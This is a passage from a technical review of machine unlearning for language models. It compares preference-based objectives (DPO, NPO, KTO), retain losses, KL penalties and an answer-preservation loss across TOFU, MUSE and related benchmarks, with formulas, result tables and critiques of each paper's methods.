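| Utility, Qin and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Utility, Mekala and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Forget quality, Qin and colleagues | 0.27 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forget quality, Mekala and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

On the two larger tasks, the first baseline is nearly useless and the second is close to intact. Mekala and colleagues also report much higher forget quality, so the better utility did not come from weaker forgetting. Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because Mekala and colleagues averaged three seeds, with a standard deviation in utility of 0.004 or less on every task, and Qin and colleagues averaged five.

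Mekala and colleagues scale the forget loss by $2/\beta$, twice Qin and colleagues' $1/\beta$, which by itself should cause more refusals. (Qin and colleagues' formula for the baseline omits the logarithms, presumably by mistake, since the same paper gives the DPO objective correctly elsewhere.) But Mekala and colleagues also tried retain weights of 1, 2 and 5, while Qin and colleagues use a weight of 1 for their own method and describe this as common practice. If Qin and colleagues' baseline also uses 1, then Mekala and colleagues' retain loss was 0.5, 1 or 2.5 times as strong as theirs, relative to the forget loss, depending on which weight the search selected. A ratio of 2.5 could plausibly explain part of the gap.

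**Learning rate and epochs.** Mekala and colleagues trained for ten epochs and tried learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Yuan and colleagues, whose DPO runs also collapsed on the larger tasks, used $10^{-5}$ for five epochs. The product of learning rate and epochs is two to ten times as large in Mekala and colleagues' runs. More training might produce more refusals, but it also gives the model more time to learn from the retain loss which authors it should still discuss, as the late recovery of utility in Maini and colleagues' supervised runs suggests.

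The search covered $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.1. A small $\beta$ favours deeper forgetting, which would help explain the high forget quality, but it is less clear why a small $\beta$ would protect utility.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of checkpoint. Qin and colleagues report the epoch with the highest forget quality, whatever its utility. If utility dips while forget quality peaks, as it did for Maini and colleagues, this rule selects the checkpoint with the lowest utility. Mekala and colleagues report the last checkpoint. Checkpoint choice cannot explain the whole gap, because Yuan and colleagues' DPO runs on the larger tasks still had zero utility at the final epoch, though they measured utility on their own 18-score scale.

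The grid contains 36 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and retain weight, and the score used to choose among them rises with both utility and forget quality. At equal forget quality, a run with a utility of 0.59 scores about seven times as high as one with 0.05, so any combination that produced widespread refusals would probably not have been selected.

The search is therefore the most likely explanation, although the results do not show which setting mattered most. We would learn more from a single run at Mekala and colleagues' chosen settings, with the retain weight or the learning rate reset to a common default, than from another comparison between whole methods.

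Yuan and colleagues provide independent evidence that the training setup can change the outcome. They repeated their experiments with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and tuned the learning rate.

| DPO with a retain loss | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, all weights trained | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Utility, LoRA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
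| Forget efficacy, all weights trained | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Forget efficacy, LoRA | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The collapse disappeared, but the model also forgot much less on the larger tasks. In the 10% result, it seems to have barely learned to refuse, rather than learned to refuse selectively. The 1% result is more encouraging because the model forgot more than in the full run and lost only a little utility.

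Mekala and colleagues' outputs raise a similar doubt about their IdkPO baseline. One IdkPO model answered a question about the profession of an author's father with "hh alloof. hopefully." GPT-4o mini judged whether each response to a forget-set question was coherent and consistent with the question, with instructions to accept clear refusals. It accepted every response on the 1% task, but only 66% on the 5% task and 65% on the 10% task.

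On the larger tasks, about a third of the responses to forget-set questions were neither acceptable answers nor clear refusals, so these models had not simply learned to decline questions about forgotten authors and answer the rest. On the 1% task, every response was acceptable, but utility was lowest, at 0.52. That would fit a model that had learned to refuse properly but did so too often, though only a count of refusals on the retain set could confirm it.

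## What do a retain loss and a KL penalty protect?

DPO's built-in KL constraint covers only the prompts in the preference data, so it is not enough to prevent excessive ignorance. Those prompts span many kinds of request in ordinary preference training, but in unlearning they are all forget-set questions, on which the model is supposed to change. Even a perfectly enforced constraint would hold back the forgetting and leave every other question unprotected. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help much, since it only makes the model stop sooner on the forget set. A retain loss and a retain KL add a term for questions on which the model should stay the same.

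### The two terms

Zhang and colleagues define them as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The first is the ordinary training loss on correct answers. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the reference model. With $\lambda$ as the weight on the added term, the regularised objectives are

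$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+RT}} &= -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}) - h_\theta(y_f)]\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+KL}} &= -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}) - h_\theta(y_f)]\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO+RT}} &= -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h_\theta(y_f)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}\\
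\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO+RT}} &= -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar h_{\text{idk}} - h_\theta(y_f)]\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}
\end{aligned}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{idk}}$ is the average log-ratio of the refusals. Many papers set $\lambda$ to 1, but that can mean different things. Maini and colleagues average the retain loss over the tokens of each answer, whereas the log-ratios in the forgetting term are sums over tokens, so a long forget-set answer can easily outweigh a retain-set answer of the same length.

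The retain loss pulls the model towards the correct token, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model's predictions. Suppose the reference model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.6, and unlearning has lowered it to 0.4. The retain loss pushes that token's logit up with a gradient of 0.6, the distance from 0.4 to 1. A KL penalty whose expectation is taken over the reference model's predictions pushes it up with a gradient of 0.2, the distance from 0.4 to 0.6. Once the probability is back at 0.6, the KL gradient on that logit is zero, but the retain loss still pushes it up with a gradient of 0.4.

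The retain loss trains the model on the true answers and can make it better at them than it was before. The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, including its mistakes and uncertainty. It doesn't require labelled correct answers, which is useful when the retain data is just text. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, so the first update comes entirely from the forget loss, and the penalty takes effect only after the model's predictions have changed.

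On TOFU, the retain loss also has an advantage in scoring because it trains on the same pool of questions that supplies three of the nine numbers in model utility. The other six come from questions about real authors and world facts, so they better test whether the protection extends beyond the training examples.

### Two directions of KL

A KL divergence changes when its two arguments swap places, and the papers do not agree on the order. Zhang and colleagues put the current model first. Maini and colleagues, who used the penalty with gradient ascent, put the reference model first:

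$$\begin{aligned}
\text{current to reference:}\quad & \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\\
\text{reference to current:}\quad & \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}
\end{aligned}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The first is large when the current model often produces something the reference model considered very unlikely. The second is large when the current model has stopped giving probability to something the reference model considered likely.

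The table gives both for three invented changes at a single position, counting all unnamed tokens as one.

| Change in the next-token probabilities | Current to reference | Reference to current |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token 0.90 → 0.30; refusal's first token 0.02 → 0.60 | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, but the refusal's first token started at 0.0001 | 4.89 | 0.99 |
| Two equally good tokens at 0.5 each → 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

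The current-to-reference KL penalty penalises a refusal that the reference model would almost never give much more heavily than the reference-to-current penalty does. The reference-to-current penalty is the stricter of the two when the model loses one of two valid answers. The current-to-reference version, which Zhang and colleagues define, therefore looks like the better choice for preventing excessive ignorance. There is a case for the TOFU paper's reference-to-current version with a method such as NPO, which can wipe out correct answers without replacing them with refusals.

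This is hard to check against published results. Zhang and colleagues describe their gradient ascent baseline with a KL penalty as the one from the TOFU paper (Maini and colleagues), but their formula reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which direction they used. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, attribute the penalty to Maini and colleagues and also write it with the current model first.

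Averaging over positions weakens the KL penalty in both directions. The TOFU version computes the divergence at every position in a retain-set example, given the correct text up to that point, and takes the mean. If the model's predictions have changed only at the first of 20 answer tokens, a divergence of 1.73 there averages out to 0.09, even though the model now refuses. The retain loss is averaged too, so a rise of 1.10 at the first token becomes 0.055. This may be part of why neither term reliably prevents refusals.

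### How much weight to give the retain loss

Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight in NPO+RT from 0 to 5 on TOFU's 10% task. Model utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then fell.

The fall occurs because a heavier retain loss leaves the forgetting term with a smaller share of each update. The rise surprised Zhang and colleagues, but it fits their suspicion that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the details. The retrained model has learned the style of such answers from 180 other authors, so it gives right and wrong answers in that style similar, fairly high probabilities. A model that has lost both the style and the facts will have different truth ratios from the retrained model.

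The best retain weight depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used a retain weight of 5 to forget 50% of the authors and 12 to forget 90%, with the NPO term's weight at 1 in both cases. For forgetting 10%, a retain weight of 5 was too high to give the best forget quality.

They did not run the same sweep for DPO, but the gradients allow a rough comparison. NPO's gradient weight starts at 1, and DPO's starts at 0.5 with the $1/\beta$ scaling. DPO+RT with a retain weight of 1 therefore starts with the same balance between the forget and retain losses as NPO+RT with a weight of 2. DPO+RT still failed the 10% task. If it used a weight of 1, as the formula for the synthetic experiment suggests, the failure was probably not due only to a low retain weight.

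On longer texts, unlearning without a retain loss can leave the model unusable. Zhou and colleagues, whose KTO results on TOFU appeared earlier, also tested NPO on MUSE with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The scores below measure how well the model answers questions about each set.

| MUSE task | Model | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Before unlearning | 63.66 | 54.63 |
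| News | Retrained | 31.73 | 55.25 |
| News | NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News | NPO+RT | 45.02 | 42.37 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 45.87 | 69.40 |
| Books | Retrained | 30.13 | 69.04 |
| Books | NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Books | NPO+RT | 0.00 | 10.57 |

NPO alone left the model unable to answer any questions. Adding a retain loss restored most of the lost ability on the News dataset, but it also restored much of the knowledge the model was supposed to forget. On the Books dataset it recovered very little, so a fixed setup for the retain loss doesn't transfer between datasets.

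### Divergence on the forget set

Some early work treated divergence from the reference model on the forget set as a goal in itself. A 2023 method by Chen and Yang subtracts this divergence from the loss, so training increases it. Zhang and colleagues measured the divergence during their own runs and concluded that treating it as a goal is a mistake.

On TOFU's 10% task, the forget-set divergence exploded under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss. Under the NPO methods, it grew much more slowly and levelled off at a moderate value. In the synthetic classification problem, the best trade-offs came at moderately large divergences. By about 1,200 steps, gradient ascent had pushed the divergence above this range, while supervised training on random labels, the counterpart of training on refusals, left it too small.

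A retrained model is also a finite distance from the reference model, so moving beyond that distance takes the unlearned model away from its target. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of holding the divergence at different levels, and a model at the right distance can still have moved in the wrong direction. The divergence is therefore more useful for detecting collapse than for confirming that unlearning succeeded.

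### How to combine forget and retain batches

The retain set is usually much larger than the forget set, so a developer must choose how many retain examples to use. Maini and colleagues randomly draw one retain example for each forget example, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set. On the 10% task, five epochs therefore cover at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain-set questions.

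In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, first presented in 2025, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) compared this 1:1 sampling with two alternatives. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about real people with little online presence, then tried to make it forget 20 of those people, using 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions. Cyclic sampling goes through the whole retain set in each epoch, repeating the forget questions as needed. Their own method, Modular Entity-Level Unlearning (MELU), does the same but pairs each person's forget questions with retain questions connected to that person, such as ones about the city where they were born. It pairs general knowledge questions at random.

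| Sampling | DPO+RT, forget efficacy | DPO+RT, utility | NPO+RT, forget efficacy | NPO+RT, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 1:1, random | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MELU | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

(These scores use only ROUGE, probability and cosine similarity, so they are not comparable with the scores of the same names in other papers.)

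The table mostly reflects how long each model trained, although Bushipaka and colleagues conclude from it that 1:1 sampling is ineffective. With batches of eight and four epochs, 1:1 sampling gives about 50 updates and cyclic sampling gives about 900. When they ran DPO with 1:1 sampling for 100 epochs, or roughly 1,200 updates, forget efficacy reached 0.79 and utility 0.78. These scores are about as good as MELU's, and forget efficacy is higher than with cyclic sampling.

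The comparison between cyclic sampling and MELU is fairer, because both use the whole retain set and take about the same number of updates. Under DPO, MELU scored 0.12 higher on forget efficacy and 0.01 lower on utility. Under NPO, the difference was negligible. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that pairing related questions makes the updates less noisy. This is plausible, but they did not measure the noise.

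Utility ended above its starting value in both the cyclic and the MELU runs. The utility scores come from test questions outside the retain set, so the retain loss seems to have taught the model something general about answering. Retain data helped DPO a lot. A run apparently without it matched the cyclic run's forget efficacy of 0.70 but had a utility of only 0.47.

The DPO results are surprisingly good compared with the near-total refusal on TOFU's larger tasks. One possible reason is that the printed DPO loss has no $1/\beta$ factor, while the NPO loss has the usual $2/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights on the forget and retain terms, DPO's forgetting gradient would start at a twentieth of NPO's, making the retain loss very strong by comparison. However, Bushipaka and colleagues took their code from an existing library, and it may not match the printed formula. Another possible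 reason is that they used LoRA, which prevented the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

They also tested the composition of the retain set. Direct neighbours are facts linked to the forgotten person, and indirect neighbours are other people in the same profession.

| Retain set | DPO+RT, forget efficacy | DPO+RT, utility | NPO+RT, forget efficacy | NPO+RT, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
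| Direct neighbours | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Indirect neighbours | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Each set also included general knowledge questions. The indirect set was more than twice as large as the direct one, so using it also meant more training. This could explain why DPO forgot more with it, but not why NPO forgot less. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend a varied retain set. The results for the full retain set with cyclic sampling support that, with utilities of 0.80 and 0.78, but none of the smaller sets is clearly best in the table.

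### Facts that appear in both sets

All of this assumes that a fact belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. A publisher may want a news article about an earthquake removed, but Wikipedia also covers the earthquake, so a model retrained without the article would still be able to answer questions about it.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK for cases where the text to forget and the text to keep share facts. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents written in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. The task is to make a model forget one document's exact wording and the facts about its own 12 professors, while keeping the facts about the 60 shared ones.

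They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scored its answers with ROUGE-L. NPO was the only preference objective they tested.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO+RT | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
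| NPO+KL | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |

NPO damaged the shared facts even though four of the five documents still supported them. More surprisingly, the scores for what the model should keep were lower with a retain term than without one.

That does not mean the retain terms caused the damage. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score for facts found only in the other documents dropped below 70. NPO stopped at 69.6. The other two runs fell from above 70 to well below it within a single epoch, so the table compares them after they had forgotten more than NPO. A comparison at equal forgetting would be more informative.

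Still, the retain terms did not solve the problem. This is expected, because the two halves of the loss work against each other when a fact appears in both the forgotten document and the retain data. NPO lowers the probability of the fact as the document words it, while the retain loss raises the probability of the same fact in other words. Both terms change the same weights, and neither separates the wording from the fact.

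### Protecting the ordinary words in a forgotten answer

Most words in a forget-set answer are harmless. In "The author was born in Lisbon", only "Lisbon" needs to be forgotten, but NPO lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Zhou and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) divide each answer into unwanted words and general words. They either ask ChatGPT to label the words, or hide each word from DistilBERT, a small language model, and count it as general if DistilBERT guesses it correctly.

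Restricting NPO to the unwanted words was not enough. On TOFU's 5% task with the Llama 2 model, ordinary NPO cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still lost 74% of it. The loss on the general words rose during training, although nothing in the objective targeted them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a preservation loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\bar y\,|\,x_f)\big]$$

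where $\bar y$ stands for the general words in the answer to forget-set question $x_f$. This is a retain loss computed inside the forget set. It slowed the loss of utility considerably but did not stop it.

Their last change was to the forgetting term. NPO acts on a token's probability, which training can lower either by reducing the token's own logit or by raising the logits of all the others. Zhou and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with the average drop in the logits of the unwanted tokens:

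$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i^{\theta}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the set of unwanted words and $z_i$ is the logit of the $i$-th one. Raising other logits no longer reduces this loss, so there is less reason for the rest of the distribution to shift.

With both terms and no retain data, the model kept over 85% of its utility on the 1% and 5% tasks and 70% on the 10% task. (These are presumably shares of the starting value, since utility began at 0.76 or below.) On the Llama 2 model, forget quality stayed above 0.90 on all three tasks.

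It did not work as well on MUSE. Utility was zero on both News and Books without a retain loss, and rose to 43.67 on News and 40.20 on Books with one. SimNPO with a retain loss did better on both. MUSE's texts were too long for ChatGPT to process, so Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT to mark the words, which may have been less accurate. Even with accurate marking, preserving the ordinary words of a forgotten book does not preserve what the model knows about other books.

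### Managing the conflict between the two gradients

A weighted sum gives forgetting and retaining a fixed exchange rate throughout training. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, rank them instead. They argue that a model that hasn't forgotten dangerous content is unacceptable however useful it is, so forgetting should come first. Their formulation is a bilevel problem, in which the solutions to one optimisation problem limit the choices in another:

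$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\max_{\theta'}\Phi(\theta'), \qquad \Phi = \mathcal{L}_f - \kappa\,\cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_f,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the method discourages their gradients from pointing the same way. If the gradients do point the same way, an update that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss.

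In practice, each round takes a few steps (5 or 10, for example) that increase $\Phi$, followed by one step that decreases $\mathcal{L}_r + \rho\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$. The number $\rho$ grows over time. On TOFU with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the results were:

| Method | 5% task, forget quality | 5% task, utility | 10% task, forget quality | 10% task, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
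| DPO with refusals | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.04 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| OFMU | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

OFMU's main gain over NPO was in utility, which stayed close to its original level of about 0.63. On a one-billion-parameter model, OFMU also forgot better on the 10% task, with a forget quality of 0.41 compared with 0.02 for NPO.

The theory is less convincing than the results. The forget loss has no upper bound, so the inner problem may have no solution. The penalty on $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ only requires a flat point, and a model that has just been fitted to the forget set is already near a flat point of $\mathcal{L}_f$. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge that their method may converge to a minimum or a saddle point, and rely on gradient ascent steps to move it away. Their convergence result for those steps assumes that $\Phi$ is convex, but gradient ascent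 is only guaranteed to find the maximum of a concave function. Some of the baselines also look weak. SimNPO scored about $10^{-106}$ on the 5% task, where Fan and colleagues had reported 0.99.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, address the conflict at each update. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the retain loss by approximately $\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\cdot\Delta\theta$, which is zero when the update is perpendicular to the retain gradient. They therefore compute the gradients of a small batch of retain examples, remove from the forgetting update any component in the space those gradients span, and apply the rest.

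Suppose the retain gradient is $(1, 0)$, the gradient of the forgetting loss is $(-3, 4)$, and the step size is 0.01. The plain update lowers the forgetting loss by about 0.25 and raises the retain loss by 0.03. After projection, the forgetting gradient is $(0, 4)$, so the update lowers the forgetting loss by 0.16 and leaves the retain loss unchanged. A separate step along the retain gradients can still lower the retain loss.

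The method can be added to any gradient-based objective, including DPO and NPO, and it measures angles after accounting for the rescaling done by optimisers such as Adam. When added to SimNPO on TOFU, it improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, both measured by extraction strength, which reflects how easily the model reproduces a text. It also raised utility by up to 8%. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, however, it lowered hazardous accuracy by only 0.36%.

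The projection's guarantee against side effects holds only for small steps, and only for the retain examples in the batch and others whose gradients lie in the span of the batch's retain gradients. A few dozen gradients span a tiny part of a space with billions of dimensions. The projection doesn't protect a question unlike any in the batch, so this method depends on a representative retain set as much as the retain loss does.

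### Unlearning without retain data

TOFU supplies a suitable retain set, but Maini and colleagues note that finding one in practice will be a separate problem. They suggest using text close in meaning to the forget set. A company that wants to remove information about one person from a model would then first have to collect data on similar people.

CALIBURN tries to reduce this need by controlling the forgetting more precisely. Yang and colleagues object to the frozen reference model in NPO for much the same reason as Fan and colleagues, since distance from an old model is a poor guide to how much forgetting remains. They replace the reference probability with one minus the model's own current probability, and apply the loss to each token separately. If $p$ is the current probability of a token in the forget-set answer, its gradient weight before averaging over the answer is

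$$w = \beta\,\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $p$. With $\beta = 2$, it is 1.98 at $p = 0.9$, 1 at $p = 0.5$, and 0.02 at $p = 0.1$. A token that has become unlikely is therefore barely pushed down any further, whatever its probability was before unlearning. NPO gives the whole answer one weight, so it keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely along with the rest.

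Yang and colleagues report a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than earlier methods on MUSE and WMDP, and say their method can remove a concept using only a few examples. In a passage about Harry Potter, it sharply lowered the probability of words such as "magical", while NPO spread the reduction over the whole text.

A token can have a high probability without carrying unwanted information. The word "of" after "in the genre" is nearly certain in any fluent model, so CALIBURN gives it as much weight as a memorised name. The loss also doesn't include any questions outside the forget set. It limits damage by stopping early on each token, but if the updates made before then still change the answers to other questions, nothing in the loss will correct them.

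## Can training penalise wrong refusals directly?

The retain loss and the retain KL both protect the correct answer to a retain-set question, but neither directly penalises the refusal that may replace it. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues added a loss that does, called the answer preservation (AP) loss. It makes refusals less likely on the retain set, while supervised training makes the same refusals more likely on the forget set. To lower both losses, the model has to learn which questions to refuse. Adding the AP loss prevented the collapse on TOFU and in a test that used questions about real people, though it protected general knowledge less well.

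### Preferring the true answer to a refusal

For each retain-set question $x$ with true answer $y$, the developer draws a refusal template $y_{\text{idk}}$ at random. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)]\big)\Big]$$

This looks like DPO with the true answer as the preferred response and the refusal as the dispreferred one. But there is no reference model, so the loss compares how likely the two responses are now, rather than how far each has moved from its starting point. Its gradient is

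$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[W\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big)\big], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Each update lowers the refusal's probability and raises the true answer's, and $W$ scales both changes. The table shows $W$ at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, for a true answer with a log-probability of −5.

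| Log-probability of the refusal | Weight $W$ |
|---|---|
| −60 | 0.004 |
| −40 | 0.03 |
| −20 | 0.18 |
| −10 | 0.38 |
| −5 | 0.50 |

At the start of unlearning, a refusal is very unlikely and the loss has almost no effect. If refusals spread beyond the forget set, the weight rises about a hundredfold. At −10 the true answer is still about 150 times more likely than that refusal, so the loss starts to counteract the spread well before the model would refuse.

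An ordinary retain loss reacts much less to this. If it averages over the tokens of a 20-token answer, as in TOFU, its weight on the answer's log-probability is 0.05 however likely the refusal has become. In the example, the AP loss pushes the true answer up less strongly than the retain loss until the refusal's log-probability reaches about −34, and more strongly after that.

The AP loss is weak against damage that does not involve refusals. Suppose unlearning lowers the true answer's log-probability from −5 to −25 and leaves the refusal's at −60. The weight is then only 0.03, although the answer has become about 500 million times less likely. The AP loss is therefore better suited to forgetting methods that teach refusals than to ones such as NPO, which mostly damage the answers.

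### Results on the invented authors

Yuan and colleagues combined the AP loss with supervised training on refusals and called the method IDK+AP. In an appendix, they also combined the AP loss with DPO. The table compares both combinations with the versions that use a retain loss. It uses the 18-score version of utility, which starts at about 0.76.

| Method | 1% task, utility | 1% task, forget efficacy | 5% task, utility | 5% task, forget efficacy | 10% task, utility | 10% task, forget efficacy |
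|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+RT | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DPO+RT | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| DPO+AP | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

IDK+AP kept nearly all of the model's utility on every task and lost little forget efficacy. On the 5% task, the model's ROUGE was 0.76 on the retain set and 0.03 on the forget set, so it had learned to refuse selectively. Training still did some damage, as the entailment score on the retain set was 0.92 after the 1% task but 0.65 after the 5% task. At 0.65, about a third of the answers contained something that did not follow from the true answer.

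DPO+AP also kept its utility but forgot much less. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but DPO's fading gradient weight may be the reason. Because the AP loss discourages refusals on similar questions, DPO's gradient may become too weak before refusals become the model's usual reply on the forget set, whereas supervised training continues to reinforce refusals until they do.

### Forgetting 20 real people

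TOFU uses invented authors who appear only in its own training data. For a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues chose 20 real people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already answer questions well. The forget set paired 20 questions about each person with the model's own answers. Another 20 people made up the retain set, and a further 20 made up the neighbour set, which the researchers used only for testing.

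| Method | Utility, neighbour set | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6145 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DPO+RT | 0.0000 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DPO+KL | 0.0000 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| IDK+RT | 0.0000 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| IDK+AP | 0.5311 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

ROUGE on the neighbour set was 0.005 or lower for all three scores of zero, so the zeros are not just an effect of the harmonic mean. With IDK+RT, the model gave almost none of the correct answers to neighbour-set questions, although their average probability was slightly higher than before unlearning (0.36 against 0.34).

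Poor tuning does not easily explain these failures, because Yuan and colleagues searched over learning rates and numbers of epochs for the baselines. But they do not mention searching over the weight of the retain loss, which could have made a difference.

The AP loss helped much less with general knowledge. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model avoids common misconceptions, IDK+AP scored 0.27, down from 0.36 and below all three baselines. Its average over the five general tests was barely better than IDK+RT's. One would expect this, since the retain set contained only questions about people.

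An untargeted method by the same team lost less on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.49. It trains the model towards maximum uncertainty about every next token in the forget set, with a retain loss to protect other knowledge. Its forget efficacy was 0.93, and its neighbour-set utility was 0.49, slightly lower than IDK+AP's. However, its sample replies to forgotten questions on TOFU were strings of meaningless characters.

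Yuan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with LoRA. On TOFU, LoRA had stopped DPO with a retain loss from collapsing, but here DPO+RT, DPO+KL and IDK+RT all scored 0.0000 on the neighbour set again. IDK+AP scored 0.53, as before, and its TriviaQA accuracy fell only to 0.47. A LoRA run that apparently used only the retain loss scored 0.48 on both the neighbour set and TriviaQA, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from fine-tuning on a small set of questions about people rather than from unlearning.

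### Repeated unlearning requests

Erasure requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to unlearn many times. Yuan and colleagues simulated this on TOFU with ten successive requests of 1%, ten of 5%, or nine of 10%. At each step, the retain set contained all the authors not yet forgotten.

With requests of 1%, IDK+AP kept its utility high throughout, while the utility of every baseline except IDK+RT fell to nearly zero at some point. With the larger requests, IDK+AP's utility declined towards the end, and it was also close to zero once 90% of the authors had been unlearned.

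The late decline was on real authors and world facts. ROUGE and entailment stayed stable on the retain set, so excessive ignorance had not returned there. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cause is the retain set shrinking from 3,600 questions at the first step to 400 at the last. The model trains on the same few questions repeatedly and soon prefers their true answers by a wide margin, so the weight $W$ drops to almost nothing. The AP loss then has little influence on anything else.

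To test a remedy, they kept the retain set at 2,000 examples by adding random ones from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of instructions and responses. This largely prevented the late decline. The result does not confirm their explanation, because Alpaca made the retain set both larger and more varied, and either change could have helped the model keep answering questions that are not about invented authors. Adding 1,600 more questions about invented authors instead would separate the two effects.

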